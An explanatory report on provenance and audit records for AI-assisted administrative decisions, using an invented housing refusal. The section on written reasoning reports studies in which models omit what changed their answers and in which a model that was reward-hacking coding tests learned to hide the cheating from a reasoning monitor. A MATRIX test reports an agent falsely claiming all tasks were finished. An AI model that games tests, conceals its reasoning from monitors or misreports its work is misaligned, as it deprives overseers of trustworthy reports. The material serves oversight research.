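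Human review doesn't necessarily improve the record. Systems that combine rules with machine learning score higher than machine learning with a human reviewer, because a rule that escalates a case also records which threshold the case crossed, while a reviewer may just click "approve".

The ratings are Solozobov's judgments, not measurements of working systems. Giving half a point for every "partly" changes the scores to 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17, which keeps the order but makes the middle scores much higher. The last column covers only groups of AI agents that delegate work to one another, so a single agent with a fixed set of tools could score better.

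Solozobov's "no" for overrides, which means that no amount of extra logging could supply the information, seems too pessimistic. In Zhao and colleagues' email example, a separate server issues approvals, so the firm can record them without relying on the AI agent. An office could do the same for any action that it can force through a checkpoint.

Solozobov also points out that a complete record can still be useless for finding an error. If the register entry is out of date but correctly formatted, the record will accurately show the wrong input. Errors usually come to light when somebody complains, and if a wrongly refused applicant never appeals, their file looks like any other refusal.

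### Which version was live and who approved it

The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues proposed in January 2026 covers the model both before and after it reaches the caseworker. Small components in their library automatically report events such as the start of a training run or the registration of a dataset. Another component sits in front of the running model and records a fingerprint of each request and response, along with the response time.

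People can enter three more types of event through a command-line tool. An approval authorizes something, such as using a dataset or putting a model into service. A waiver allows a departure from the normal controls, and an attestation states that something is true, for example that the licence permits a particular use. Each has a named owner and a reason or statement, and can set limits, such as allowing only a pilot in one district.

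If the supplier had changed the summarizer's instructions on 10 May, two days before the refusal, the trail could show the change, who authorized it and whether anyone tested it first. The office would have a good reason to recheck every summary since 10 May. But Ojewale and colleagues warn that a trail shows the order of events and doesn't show that one caused another.

The approvals in this design mostly concern models and deployments. A complete trail could show who approved version 4.1 for use in the office without showing who approved the decision to refuse this applicant. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the idea with two invented cases, a bank's chatbot and a tool for drafting medical notes, and provide a small sample log. They present the library as a proof of concept, not as a test of whether staff would fill in the reasons properly.

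### Correct actions with the wrong sources

An AI agent can reach the right answer for a bad reason. Salas (2026) tested this in *Correct Is Not Governed* with MATRIX, software that keeps a versioned record of rules, facts, tasks and evidence. Salas distinguishes decision provenance (which rules and facts governed a choice), execution provenance (what proves that a task was completed) and change provenance (which earlier work depends on a rule or fact that has since changed). Singh and colleagues use "decision provenance" more broadly.

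An AI agent's citations are sound when every record it cites governs the case. When all the governing records are needed to justify the decision, the citations are complete if they include every one of them. Suppose only version 7 of the housing policy applies, but the agent cites both version 7 and a draft of version 8 when it refuses an application. The draft may not have changed the decision, but citing it makes the citations unsound, and the applicant could waste time arguing about it.

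The first test had five scenarios and 13 documents, including drafts, expired exceptions and research notes. A small language model, Phi-4, ran each scenario three times. With ordinary document retrieval, it chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six it cited a document that didn't govern the case, even though its instructions were to reject drafts and research notes.

MATRIX adds a separate step in which the model selects the documents that apply, and then ties the later work to that selection. One version did this only when the model signalled that the case went beyond its brief. It produced no wrong citations in 15 runs and needed 36 model calls. The other version did it every time, produced two wrong citations, and needed 41 calls. Ordinary retrieval needed 30. Salas can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra step and how much from the record.

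In the second test, an AI agent had to complete six tasks to approve a new supplier, but the evidence for one of them was missing. The model first reviewed its own plan, which was correct. In all three runs, it then reported that all the work was finished. MATRIX kept the task without evidence open each time because it required evidence rather than the model's statement.

The third test changed a privacy rule after the work was done. Without a record of which tasks depended on the rule, the only safe course was to repeat all six tasks in each of the three runs, for a total of 18 repetitions. MATRIX repeated one task per run, for a total of three. The housing office could use a similar system when a register entry turns out to be wrong, to redo only the decisions that relied on it. In the test, however, MATRIX was notified of the change and already had the dependencies in its records.

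Salas designed the software and the main tests, and also reports a test that MATRIX failed. MATRIX can block a decision if the file lacks a required type of source. In 12 runs on Salas's own files with a missing source, the model's output never suggested escalating the case, but MATRIX escalated all 12. It wrongly blocked none of the 120 runs with complete files.

Salas then had separate AI sessions write and review 30 new files. MATRIX blocked all 23 incomplete files, but also all seven complete ones. After a repair, it passed only three of 20 complete files in another set. An office could easily have the same problem if, for example, it required a tenancy agreement for every refusal. That rule might work on the files its designers had in mind but block a case in which the evidence was a landlord's letter.

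### A record of the options turned down

PROV handles rejected options badly, and DecPROV's workaround does not give them their own entries. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a "decision artifact" that lists every option the software considered, the result of each policy check, and the reason for each rejection.

Chernov tested it on policies for Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of computers. Kubernetes already has admission control, which accepts or rejects one proposed change at a time and logs the result. For ten decisions, Chernov asked which of six audit questions someone could answer from the record alone:

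| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it choose? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an acceptable option available? | Yes | No |
| Can someone rederive the choice? | Yes | No |

The score of six to two is less impressive than it looks, because Chernov wrote the questions and three of them are about choosing among options, which admission control never does. The policies and test cases did come from an outside library. The rederivation test picks the highest-ranked option that passed the policy checks and compares it with the recorded choice. The two matched for all ten decisions, which shows that the record is consistent with itself but doesn't show that the ranking was sensible.

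The prototype also recorded only three of the artifact's seven planned parts in full. It recorded three more partially and omitted the circumstances at the time of the decision, so a seventh question about those circumstances would have scored zero. In the example that Chernov prints, the "rationale" is the name of the chosen option and a score of 2.00, from which a refused applicant would learn very little.

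The outside library exposed weaknesses in Chernov's design. The first rule format could express only 3 of the library's 49 policies, and an extended version could express 28. The final version's results matched the library's on all 42 test cases it could handle. A second set of policies, for access control, showed that the original design allowed anything no rule forbade. Those policies are meant to deny anything no rule permits, so the original design would have granted access by default.

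Brain API can include human approval as a step in a plan, but Chernov deliberately left the management of such steps to other software. Brain API suits choices with clear policy checks. In each of the ten decisions, one option complied with the policy and one didn't, whereas a housing manager may have to weigh several lawful options.

### Evidence for individual claims

Tracing the false tenancy in the graph of the housing refusal required a separate identifier for that one statement. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) automates a version of this. It splits an AI system's answer into single claims, searches the stored sources for the most relevant passages, and marks each claim as supported or unsupported. It checks numbers more strictly, including their units and scale.

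They tried it in two settings:

| | Investment advice | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Sources searched | Data and logs from eight AI agents | Wikipedia |
| Runs | 840 | 723 |
| Claims checked | 23,093 | 3,082 |
| Claims marked as supported | 87.4% | 69.6% |
| Average time per run | 85 seconds | 161 seconds |

Saxena and colleagues all work for the company Domyn, and they used Domyn's own language model to judge whether claims were supported. They did not compare their system with another. No person checked a sample of the verdicts, so nobody knows how many of the claims judged to be supported actually were. The sources for the investment advice also included the logs of the AI agents that produced it. If an agent invented a figure and wrote it to its log, the software could find the figure there and mark the final claim as supported.

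In the housing refusal, such a check might flag a tenancy that the model had invented. It would probably pass a tenancy taken from an out-of-date register entry, because the entry supports the claim.

The search also runs after the model has answered, so it finds passages that agree with a claim, which may not be the ones that led the model to make it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing AI agents, treats influence and support as separate relations. A false note in an AI agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any claim, and the model might never have used a good reason for refusal that was in the case file. PROV has no standard relation for support or contradiction, so an office would have to add its own.

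Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests a whole chain of provenance, from the sources through the AI agent's steps to the final claim. They also found little reporting of records that reveal tampering. They built the catalogue by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some works.

### Written reasoning as the recorded reason

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If an office could trust this text, it could store the reasoning with the draft as a record of why the model made each recommendation. Souza and colleagues do roughly this in one of their queries, which retrieves the model's response to explain a printing decision.

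*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that it is generally impossible to reconstruct an AI agent's reasoning later from the software's saved state, so the software has to record it at the time. Recording it promptly would address the courts' objection to late explanations, but the model's account of its reasoning could still be false when the model wrote it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may no longer apply, but the experiment shows that fluent reasoning can omit what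 changed the answer. In a case file, the equivalent of a hint might be an earlier official's note that the applicant is "probably housed already".

Training can make the omissions worse. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat during training on coding tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Its written reasoning often described the plan openly. The researchers then had a second model read the reasoning, and penalized the first model when the reasoning showed signs of cheating. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer revealed it. The researchers therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure directly on written reasoning.

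These experiments involved coding tasks and don't show how often models in general hide what they do. But the result is a serious problem for anyone using written reasoning as a decision record. The housing office couldn't tell from the text whether its supplier had trained the model in this way. An auditor who saw fewer suspicious passages after an upgrade might conclude that the model had become more careful.

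The model's written reasoning is still worth keeping, because it can lead an investigator to a misread date or an overlooked document. In a PROV graph, it should be an entity attributed to the AI agent, like any other statement the model produced. To find out whether the tenancy mattered, the office could remove it from the prompt and run the model many times. If the model still recommended refusal just as often, the tenancy probably didn't lead to the recommendation, even if the written reasoning had cited it. The office would need the original prompt, the settings and access to the same model version. The test wouldn't show why the manager approved the recommendation.

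## Recording human edits and approvals

The records of AI agents cover only the machine's part in the housing refusal. An appeal panel would also need to tell the caseworker's text from the model's and know what the manager did before clicking "approve".

### Counting changed words

The simplest method is to save the text at each handover and compare the versions. A typical comparison program looks for the longest sequence of words that both versions contain in the same order. It marks the remaining words as deleted if they are in the old version and inserted if they are in the new one. If the office saved the model's original summary, the inserted words presumably came from the caseworker.

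It is then tempting to report a percentage. Suppose the false sentence in the letter reads "The applicant is currently a tenant at another address", and that the model wrote it. The caseworker could have treated it in several ways:

| Edit | Resulting sentence | Words from the caseworker | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The applicant is currently a tenant at another address | 0 of 9 | Another tenancy |
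| Add "not" | The applicant is not currently a tenant at another address | 1 of 10 | No other tenancy |
| Rewrite | Records show that this person already rents somewhere else | 9 of 9 | Another tenancy |

Word count is a poor measure of how much an edit matters. By that measure, the caseworker contributed 10% of the second sentence and all of the third. But adding "not" to the second would have reversed the finding and removed the ground for refusal, while the rewrite of the third only repeats the model's error in new words. Word count also misses deletions. If the summary also mentioned a notice ending the tenancy in March and the caseworker cut that sentence, the most important edit in the file would add no words to the final text.

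PROV's revision relation doesn't measure the change either. The office could give each version of the sentence its own identifier:

```
wasDerivedFrom(sentenceV2, sentenceV1, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
wasAttributedTo(sentenceV1, modelService)
wasAttributedTo(sentenceV2, caseworker)
```

Recording the edit as a revision shows who produced each version but not how the new word changed the meaning. It also doesn't show that nine words in the second version came from the model, and attributing that version to both the model and the human editor wouldn't show how much each contributed. A revision also implies that the two sentences present aspects of the same thing, which is an odd way to describe a statement and its denial. An appeal panel would probably learn most from seeing the two sentences side by side.

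### Marking AI-written text

Saved versions can't show whether a caseworker typed a paragraph or pasted it from another AI tool. Tracking inside the text editor can record each insertion, deletion and paste as it happens, and whether the user accepted a suggestion. It would show the paste, but not that a caseworker had retyped the paragraph from a second screen. It would also store every false start and pause, which is a lot to collect about someone writing a recommendation.

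Programmers have more developed tools for recording human edits. In January 2026, the company behind the Cursor coding tool published a draft format called Agent Trace. Each record identifies a range of lines in a file, labels the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can link to the conversation that produced the code. Git AI, an open-source add-on for the version-control system Git, stores similar information in notes attached to each saved change.

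Both rely on coding tools to report their own work, so a tool that doesn't report it leaves a gap. Line numbers also go out of date as people move code around, and the Agent Trace draft leaves it to each tool to handle merged or reordered changes. A line is also a coarse unit. The label "mixed" is equally accurate whether a programmer adds "not" to a condition that an AI model wrote or corrects a spelling mistake in a comment on the same line.

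Coarser labels can be unreliable too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with two separate records of AI use, a "created-by-ai" label on pull requests (proposed code changes) and the usage logs of two coding tools. The logs showed no AI use by 113 developers, but 36 of them had submitted at least one pull request with the label. Another 87 developers had a labelled pull request from before their first logged use. Some had probably used tools that the logs didn't cover. The researchers also couldn't see how the company attached its labels. By the end of the study about 90% of pull requests had the label, so it no longer distinguished much between them.

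### Human steering in PROV-DfA

Another approach is to record the human intervention. In *Provenance of Dynamic Adaptations in User-steered Dataflows*, Souza and Mattoso proposed PROV-DfA to record the changes people make to scientific computations as the computations run. In their example, a simulation of underwater sediment flows for the oil and gas industry can run for weeks, and its main program has more than 70 settings. The user changed some of these settings during the run and lost track of the changes.

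PROV-DfA represents each change as an activity called an adaptation. It records who made the change, when, and, if the user writes one, a description of what was going on. A new value is stored as a revision of the old one, so a reader can see that someone loosened an error tolerance from 0.00001 to 0.001. The adaptation also links to the computations that were running at the time, so the user can compare, say, the results ten iterations before and after. If the user removes data from the run, the database keeps it and records the removal.

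*Keeping Track of User Steering Actions in Dynamic Workflows* (Souza, Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes DfAdapter, a working tool that records the changes users make to a running program. A programmer marks the points in the code where a change is safe, usually the start of an iteration. DfAdapter records the user's request when it is sent, then records the change when the program applies it at the next safe point. In an oil and gas simulation, the tracking took less than 1% of the running time.

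This would work well for structured fields in the housing office. If the caseworker changed the tenancy's end date from blank to 31 March, the record would contain both values, the caseworker's name and the time. It works less well for prose, and it doesn't cover approvals, because a manager who reads everything without changing anything has made no adaptation. Souza and Mattoso left the recording of people's analysis to future work.

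PROV-DfA uses "was informed by" to connect a changed value to the adaptation, but PROV allows that relation only between two activities, so a PROV validator should reject such a record. An office that borrowed the idea could use "was generated by" for new values instead.

### The user's state and assessment

Taufer, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data*, argue that existing records cover either the AI model or the user's work, but not how the two affect each other. Their format treats each exchange as a change from one state of the work to the next:

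*S*ᵢ → (*R*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ, *F*ᵢ) → *S*ᵢ₊₁

*S*ᵢ is the state of the work before the exchange, which includes what is on the computer, such as code and error messages, but not what the user is thinking. *R*ᵢ is the user's request, *A*ᵢ is the AI's answer and *F*ᵢ is the user's assessment of the answer. In the housing office, *S*ᵢ might be a draft with an empty tenancy section, *R*ᵢ could be "Does the applicant have another tenancy?" and *A*ᵢ could be "Yes". For *F*ᵢ, the caseworker might rate the answer, or show an assessment indirectly by opening the register or pasting the answer into the draft.

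Taufer and colleagues recorded about 800 exchanges between 35 students and an AI assistant across four programming assignments. In 37 of the 140 student-assignment pairs, the student had access to the assistant but never used it. The AI log looks the same for a student who needed no help and one who was stuck and didn't ask, so the researchers told them apart by checking how much of the student's code had run successfully. The number of exchanges was a poor guide to progress; its correlation with the number of code sections that ran was only 0.12.

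The format keeps observations separate from conclusions. An error message is an observation, and "the student was asking for help with an error" is a conclusion reached by applying a stated rule to it. An office should separate them too, because "the caseworker relied on the summary" is also a conclusion, and an applicant may want to dispute it.

The classroom results don't transfer easily, though. Taufer and colleagues count code as successful if it runs without an error, even if its answer is wrong. A recommendation has no equivalent test, because entering a false tenancy doesn't cause an error. The paper also defines a rate of explicit feedback but doesn't report it, so it's unclear how often users would record an assessment.

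### Approving each claim

A caseworker who approves a decision may have checked the household size but taken the tenancy on trust. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, from April 2026, proposes a record that could in principle show this difference, because it splits an AI-drafted argument into separate claims, rules, evidence and assumptions. Software adds a claim to the decision record only if the claim links to evidence from an approved source or is labelled as an assumption that needs a person's approval. Each part the model wrote must also link to the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and any edits a person made.

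The false tenancy could pass all of this, because an out-of-date register entry would presumably still count as evidence from an approved source. The claim would then not count as an assumption, so nobody would have to approve it individually. The edit history wouldn't reveal the error either, because unedited claims are acceptable. And although the design records edits for each part, it describes reviewers as approving or modifying the "resulting argument", so a single click could approve every claim at once.

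The office could require a separate approval for each claim. That would give a more detailed record if the manager took each one seriously, but a manager facing 40 checkboxes might well tick them all.

### What an approval event proves

Suppose the log has an entry reading "11:02, manager approved". Between that entry and the conclusion that the manager agreed with the refusal, there are several steps. The manager clicked the button, opened the material, read it and formed a judgment about it. Different kinds of capture reach different steps:

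| Evidence | Clicked | Opened | Read | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval event | Yes, or someone using the manager's account did | No | No | No |
| Log of opened documents | No | Yes, in that system | No | No |
| Time on each page, with scrolling | No | Yes, in that system | Can make it implausible, but can't confirm it | No |
| Edits and comments | No | Usually | Suggests it for that passage | Some evidence |
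| The manager's written reasons | No | Only if they include details found nowhere else | Same | Some evidence |

Recorded viewing time is most useful for ruling things out. In the worked graph, the manager had the recommendation open for four minutes. At a typical adult reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the manager could have read about 960 words, enough for a two-page recommendation but not a 60-page case file. If the manager claims to have read the file, it must have been on another occasion. The manager could also have opened the recommendation, answered a message and clicked "approve" without reading it.

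What the person was doing also matters. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research on AI-written pull requests in which people were often steering the AI agent rather than independently reviewing its code. A log could record both as human activity. If the caseworker told the model to "make the case for refusal clearer" and then approved the result, the office shouldn't count that as an independent check.

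### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known evidence about approval times comes from Cigna, a large US health insurer. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, because it did not consider the test "medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors had signed the denial letter, so a patient would assume that a doctor had considered the case.

In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on internal documents suggesting that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022 through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna would cover the test or procedure. According to former employees, doctors then signed off on denying the mismatches in batches without opening the patients'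 files, and one said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

ProPublica doesn't explain how Cigna measured the time, but the number of denials alone suggests that each claim got little of it. The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. An outside reviewer later found van Terheyden's blood test justified, and Cigna paid for it.

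Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a fuller, undated statement, Cigna says the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and accounts for denials of less than 1% of all claims. Cigna also says medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match. It doesn't mention the 1.2 seconds, and its percentages are compatible with ProPublica's figures.

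Patients sued, arguing that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. One of them learned about PxDx only from ProPublica's article, according to allegations summarized in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge let part of the case continue. The judge rejected a reading of the plan under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", Courthouse News reported. In that ruling, the judge assessed the patients' allegations and made no findings of fact. In its reply to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on these patients' claims broke federal benefits law. The parties were still taking depositions in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order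 to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

Quick approval may be fine when a claim depends only on whether two codes match, since a doctor may have little to add. An accurate record would then state that a rule denied the claim and a doctor released the batch. A doctor's signature on a letter about medical necessity suggests that the doctor did much more than that. The housing office's letters would be misleading in the same way if they said "after careful consideration by a manager" when the manager had approved them 50 at a time.

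### Review at a firm that doubled its output

He and colleagues offer more systematic evidence from a company with several hundred engineers, based on 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

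| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share with only silent approvals barely changed, but volume grew so much that the typical reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals. That reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month. Reviewers apparently handled most of the extra work by approving without comment.

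A careful reviewer may find nothing to correct, so a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code. The number of changes that developers later reversed rose more slowly than the number of pull requests, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses outages and code that is hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. It still shows that the meaning of an approval can change while the event in the log stays the same. An auditor who treated approvals from 2024 and 2026 as equivalent would miss this change.

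Bots also produced about 38% of the review entries, so a record has to separate automated approvals from human ones. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes how the growing volume can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Some firms no longer want human reviews. The paper quotes the company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents, which prohibit humans from reviewing the code. That policy may be unwise, but readers of the resulting records would not mistake them for proof of human judgment.

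*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. A human other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with such traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

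### Whether to record review time

The housing office's case system probably already has most of the data, because it logs when a manager opens a recommendation and when the manager approves it. These times can rule out some claims about a single case, and they can also show changes across many cases. If the typical approval took 12 minutes before the office bought the summarizer and four minutes afterwards, the office would have good reason to check a sample of refusals, even if each approval looked normal on its own.

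The time between opening and approval is easy to misread. A manager may open a recommendation at 10:20, take a phone call and approve it at 11:02 after a glance, and the log would show 42 minutes, which could look like careful review. The figures from He and colleagues have a similar limitation. Pull requests with the AI label took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging or closing, but that is elapsed time, which includes nights and waiting for the author. Recording scrolling and typing would help detect an idle screen, but it would not show whether the manager was reading a paper copy.

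A short review time can also reflect skill. An experienced manager may go straight to the tenancy agreement and settle the question in two minutes, while a new one spends half an hour on the medical report and overlooks the end date. An appeal panel should therefore treat a fast approval as a reason to ask questions. Speed alone rules out individual review only in extreme cases, such as 121,000 denials in two months.

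Managers can use the same records to push staff to work faster. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. A 2022 dashboard listed a handling time of four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance, according to an article republished by PNHP, a US campaign group of doctors. Medical directors complained that they couldn't do the job well in that time. A minimum time could also backfire. If the housing office required ten minutes per approval, some managers would leave the file open until the ten minutes had passed. Staff who expect either kind of target have reason to resist the recording. The office could reduce these risks by giving individual times only to auditors and appeal panels, and giving supervisors figures for whole teams.

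To learn whether managers exercise judgment, the office would need other evidence. Before each refusal, it could ask the manager a question that the summary doesn't answer, such as which document shows the tenancy's start date. A correct answer would be decent evidence that someone had opened the file. The office could also plant errors in test recommendations and count how many the managers catch, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. It would have to keep the test cases separate from real applicants' files. The catch rate would show how managers usually work, but it wouldn't establish what this manager did at 11:02.

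## User studies and surveys of record-keeping

A good record of the housing refusal would help only if the applicant or an appeal panel could use it and staff kept it honestly. Researchers have studied both conditions, mostly on a small scale. The people who read records in their tests were company and council staff, software practitioners and a few volunteers. No judge, auditor or ombudsman seems to have taken part in a test with a real or realistic case to decide.

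### From a PROV graph to a sentence

Few loan applicants could read a PROV graph, so researchers at King's College London and the University of Southampton wrote software that turns one into plain English. They worked with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020) starts with an invented loan company that uses a model to estimate the chance that a borrower won't repay. The company automatically rejects applicants above 50% and approves those at 20% or below, and a loan officer decides the rest.

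In two workshops with ICO experts, the team collected questions people might ask about a loan decision and sorted them into 13 kinds. The housing applicant would want to ask at least two of these, where the data came from and whether it was up to date. The demonstration software answers eight of the 13. It leaves out questions about fairness and bias because the team found no agreed definitions. It also leaves out two kinds about what people do outside the software, such as how they chose the 50% threshold.

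A follow-up project, PLEAD, added scenarios about credit cards and school places. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* explains how the software builds each sentence. Adapted to the housing refusal, it would work like this:

1. A query starts at the decision and follows derivations back to every item of a chosen type, such as a tenancy record.
2. The query returns those items with their details, such as an identifier and the organization that supplied them.
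3. A sentence plan has gaps for these details, and the software fills them in: "We refused your application because of a tenancy record (register/4417) supplied by the tenancy register."
4. A dictionary adjusts the wording for the reader, so the applicant reads "your application" and staff read "their application".

The engineers chose fixed sentence plans over generative AI, which can make false statements, because a legally required explanation must not mislead. The software would still repeat the false tenancy because the record contains it.

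The sentences can also go beyond what the graph supports. One plan generates a statement that particular payment records affected the applicant's credit score, but its query selects every credit record that the decision derives from, directly or through a chain of derivations. Because derivation in PROV isn't transitive, a record could be on that chain without having affected anything. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, that their record shows which data went into the model but not which data made a difference.

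Their sample graph also shows how little this kind of explanation may reveal about a person's judgment. The model recommended approving a loan, but the simulated officer rejected it. The graph lists everything the officer used, including the model's recommendation, but not why the officer disagreed with it.

Once the software was ready, the engineers needed about two hours per sentence of explanation for the school scenario. Across the credit card and school scenarios, they had to revise earlier work 13 times, sometimes because the provenance record lacked a detail they needed for a sentence. An office would therefore do well to draft its explanations before deciding what to record.

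### Who judged the explanations

*A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2022) describes focus groups at Experian UK, a credit reference agency, and in Southampton City Council's school admissions team. Eight people from the agency and four from the admissions team gave feedback. Focus group participants compared the sample explanations with what their own organizations already provided, and all said the new ones went further and would be easier to understand.

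This is encouraging, but the participants all had jobs producing explanations or answering the public's questions, and none took part as a loan applicant or a parent. Their organizations had also helped design the scenarios. A favorable opinion doesn't show that a reader could use an explanation to find an error, and Tsakalakis and colleagues say that a comprehensive evaluation is still necessary.

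Two inconsistencies in the printed samples suggest what such an evaluation might catch. A sample school letter tells parents that their son ranked 33rd among children who qualified by distance, and that places ran out at 18th. The numbers of children admitted under the school's five criteria add up to 185, but the letter gives the school's admission number as 175. In the loan example, the same payment record is a "late payment" in the applicant's version and a "missed payment" in the staff version. A parent preparing an appeal would have more reason to add up the numbers than a staff member comparing two styles of letter.

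The two versions of the loan explanation also differ in what they disclose. The bank's staff can read that the applicant scored 715 against a threshold of 750, and that the bank ruled out offering a different amount. The applicant reads only about a negative credit history and three late payments. The staff version would be more useful to someone who wants to contest the decision.

In *Disclosure by Design* (2022), Norval, Cornelius, Cobbe and Singh examined how to design disclosures that people can use. A direct test of provenance records would not be hard to set up. Researchers could give members of appeal panels a set of invented refusals, some with a planted error. Half the members would get the letter and the case file, and the other half would also get the provenance record. The researchers would then compare how many errors each group found and how long it took.

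### Checking a model's answer against its source

The caseworker instead needs to check the model's summary quickly against a long file. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tested a similar task, in which eight people checked a language model's answers about documents under three conditions. In one, they saw source text selected by BLIP, the paper's own system; in another, they saw passages from an ordinary retrieval system, which looks for text similar to the question; and in the third, they saw no source text.

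Participants said BLIP gave the right amount of information 82% of the time, and they rated the retrieved passages as less effective. One complained that the passages looked "more like a search result than provenance". When participants had too little source text, or none, they often resorted to searching the document for keywords. Long extracts were hard to interpret even when they contained nothing unnecessary.

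With only eight participants, the percentages are rough, and someone who finds an extract useful would not necessarily catch a wrong answer. The return to keyword search still matters, because such a search would be a poor check in the housing case. A caseworker who searched the file for "tenancy" would find the old agreement and might take it as confirmation, but would miss the notice ending it if that notice said only that the applicant had "moved out".

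*Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) describes a chatbot that lets people ask follow-up questions about a provenance record. The paper reports results for several chat personas and suggests using hundreds or thousands of them in future evaluations. Personas can reveal obvious faults with little effort, but they can't show whether a worried applicant would understand the answers.

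### What 22 studies of AI documentation found

A larger body of research covers documentation of AI systems, such as model cards, which describe a model's purpose, performance and limits. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed formats and 22 empirical studies. It lists eleven studies of practitioners in controlled settings and seven of practitioners at their normal work; the others analyzed published documents. Its classification has no category for tests with auditors, regulators or the people a system affects.

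The studies found only limited direct evidence that documentation improves governance. In one, practitioners who had a description of a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting, but those without it often recognized similar concerns once the researcher asked. Both groups struggled to say what they would do about the concerns. If the same holds in the housing office, asking managers a pointed question before each refusal might achieve as much as a detailed record and cost less.

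Practitioners often skimmed the documents and then asked someone. This suits the ombudsman, who would use a provenance record mainly to work out what to ask and whom. It works less well for the housing office when the questions are about the language model, because the model's developers work for another company and may not answer.

The review also found that organizations rarely prioritized documentation unless a regulator or client demanded it. The people who wrote the documentation were often not the ones who benefited from it, the same mismatch that discouraged designers from recording their reasons in the 1980s. Practitioners in a hurry copied text from documents about other systems or left questions blank. Fewer than 30% of public model cards included evaluation results, and some public documentation gave the wrong license.

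Many practitioners wanted to automate documentation. Software can fill in a model's version number, but it can't easily supply the reason for a choice, so someone has to write and update that by hand. Winecoff and Bogen warn that the most important parts of a document may therefore be the most likely to go out of date.

The review selected studies for relevance instead of sampling systematically, and it acknowledges that other researchers might have reached different conclusions. The studies also concern systems, not individual decisions. A team updates a model card occasionally, but a caseworker might have to complete a decision record several times a day and would probably be more tempted to paste in old text.

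### Agre's theory of capture

Keeping records can change the work that the records describe. In the early 1990s, Philip Agre developed a theory of this, which he called "capture". Agre observed that computers don't simply record what people do. An organization first has to describe the work in units that a computer can track, and then get people to work in those units. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, summarize the theory in five phases, to which the table adds invented examples from the housing office:

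| Phase | What the organization does | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Identifies the basic units of the work | A case consists of summarizing, editing and approving |
| Articulation | Defines how the units fit together | Approval must follow an edit |
| Imposition | Gets people to work that way | The case system won't release a letter without both steps |
| Instrumentation | Collects data on the work, and people begin to adapt to the collection | A caseworker with nothing to correct changes a comma so that the system registers an edit |
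| Elaboration | Stores, analyzes and combines the records | The office reports that staff edited every summary |

Every log entry in this example is accurate, since the caseworker did make an edit and the manager did approve it. But the rule has changed what an edit means, so an auditor would be wrong to treat edits as evidence of careful checking. Work that doesn't fit the units, such as a phone call to the applicant's last landlord, may go unrecorded.

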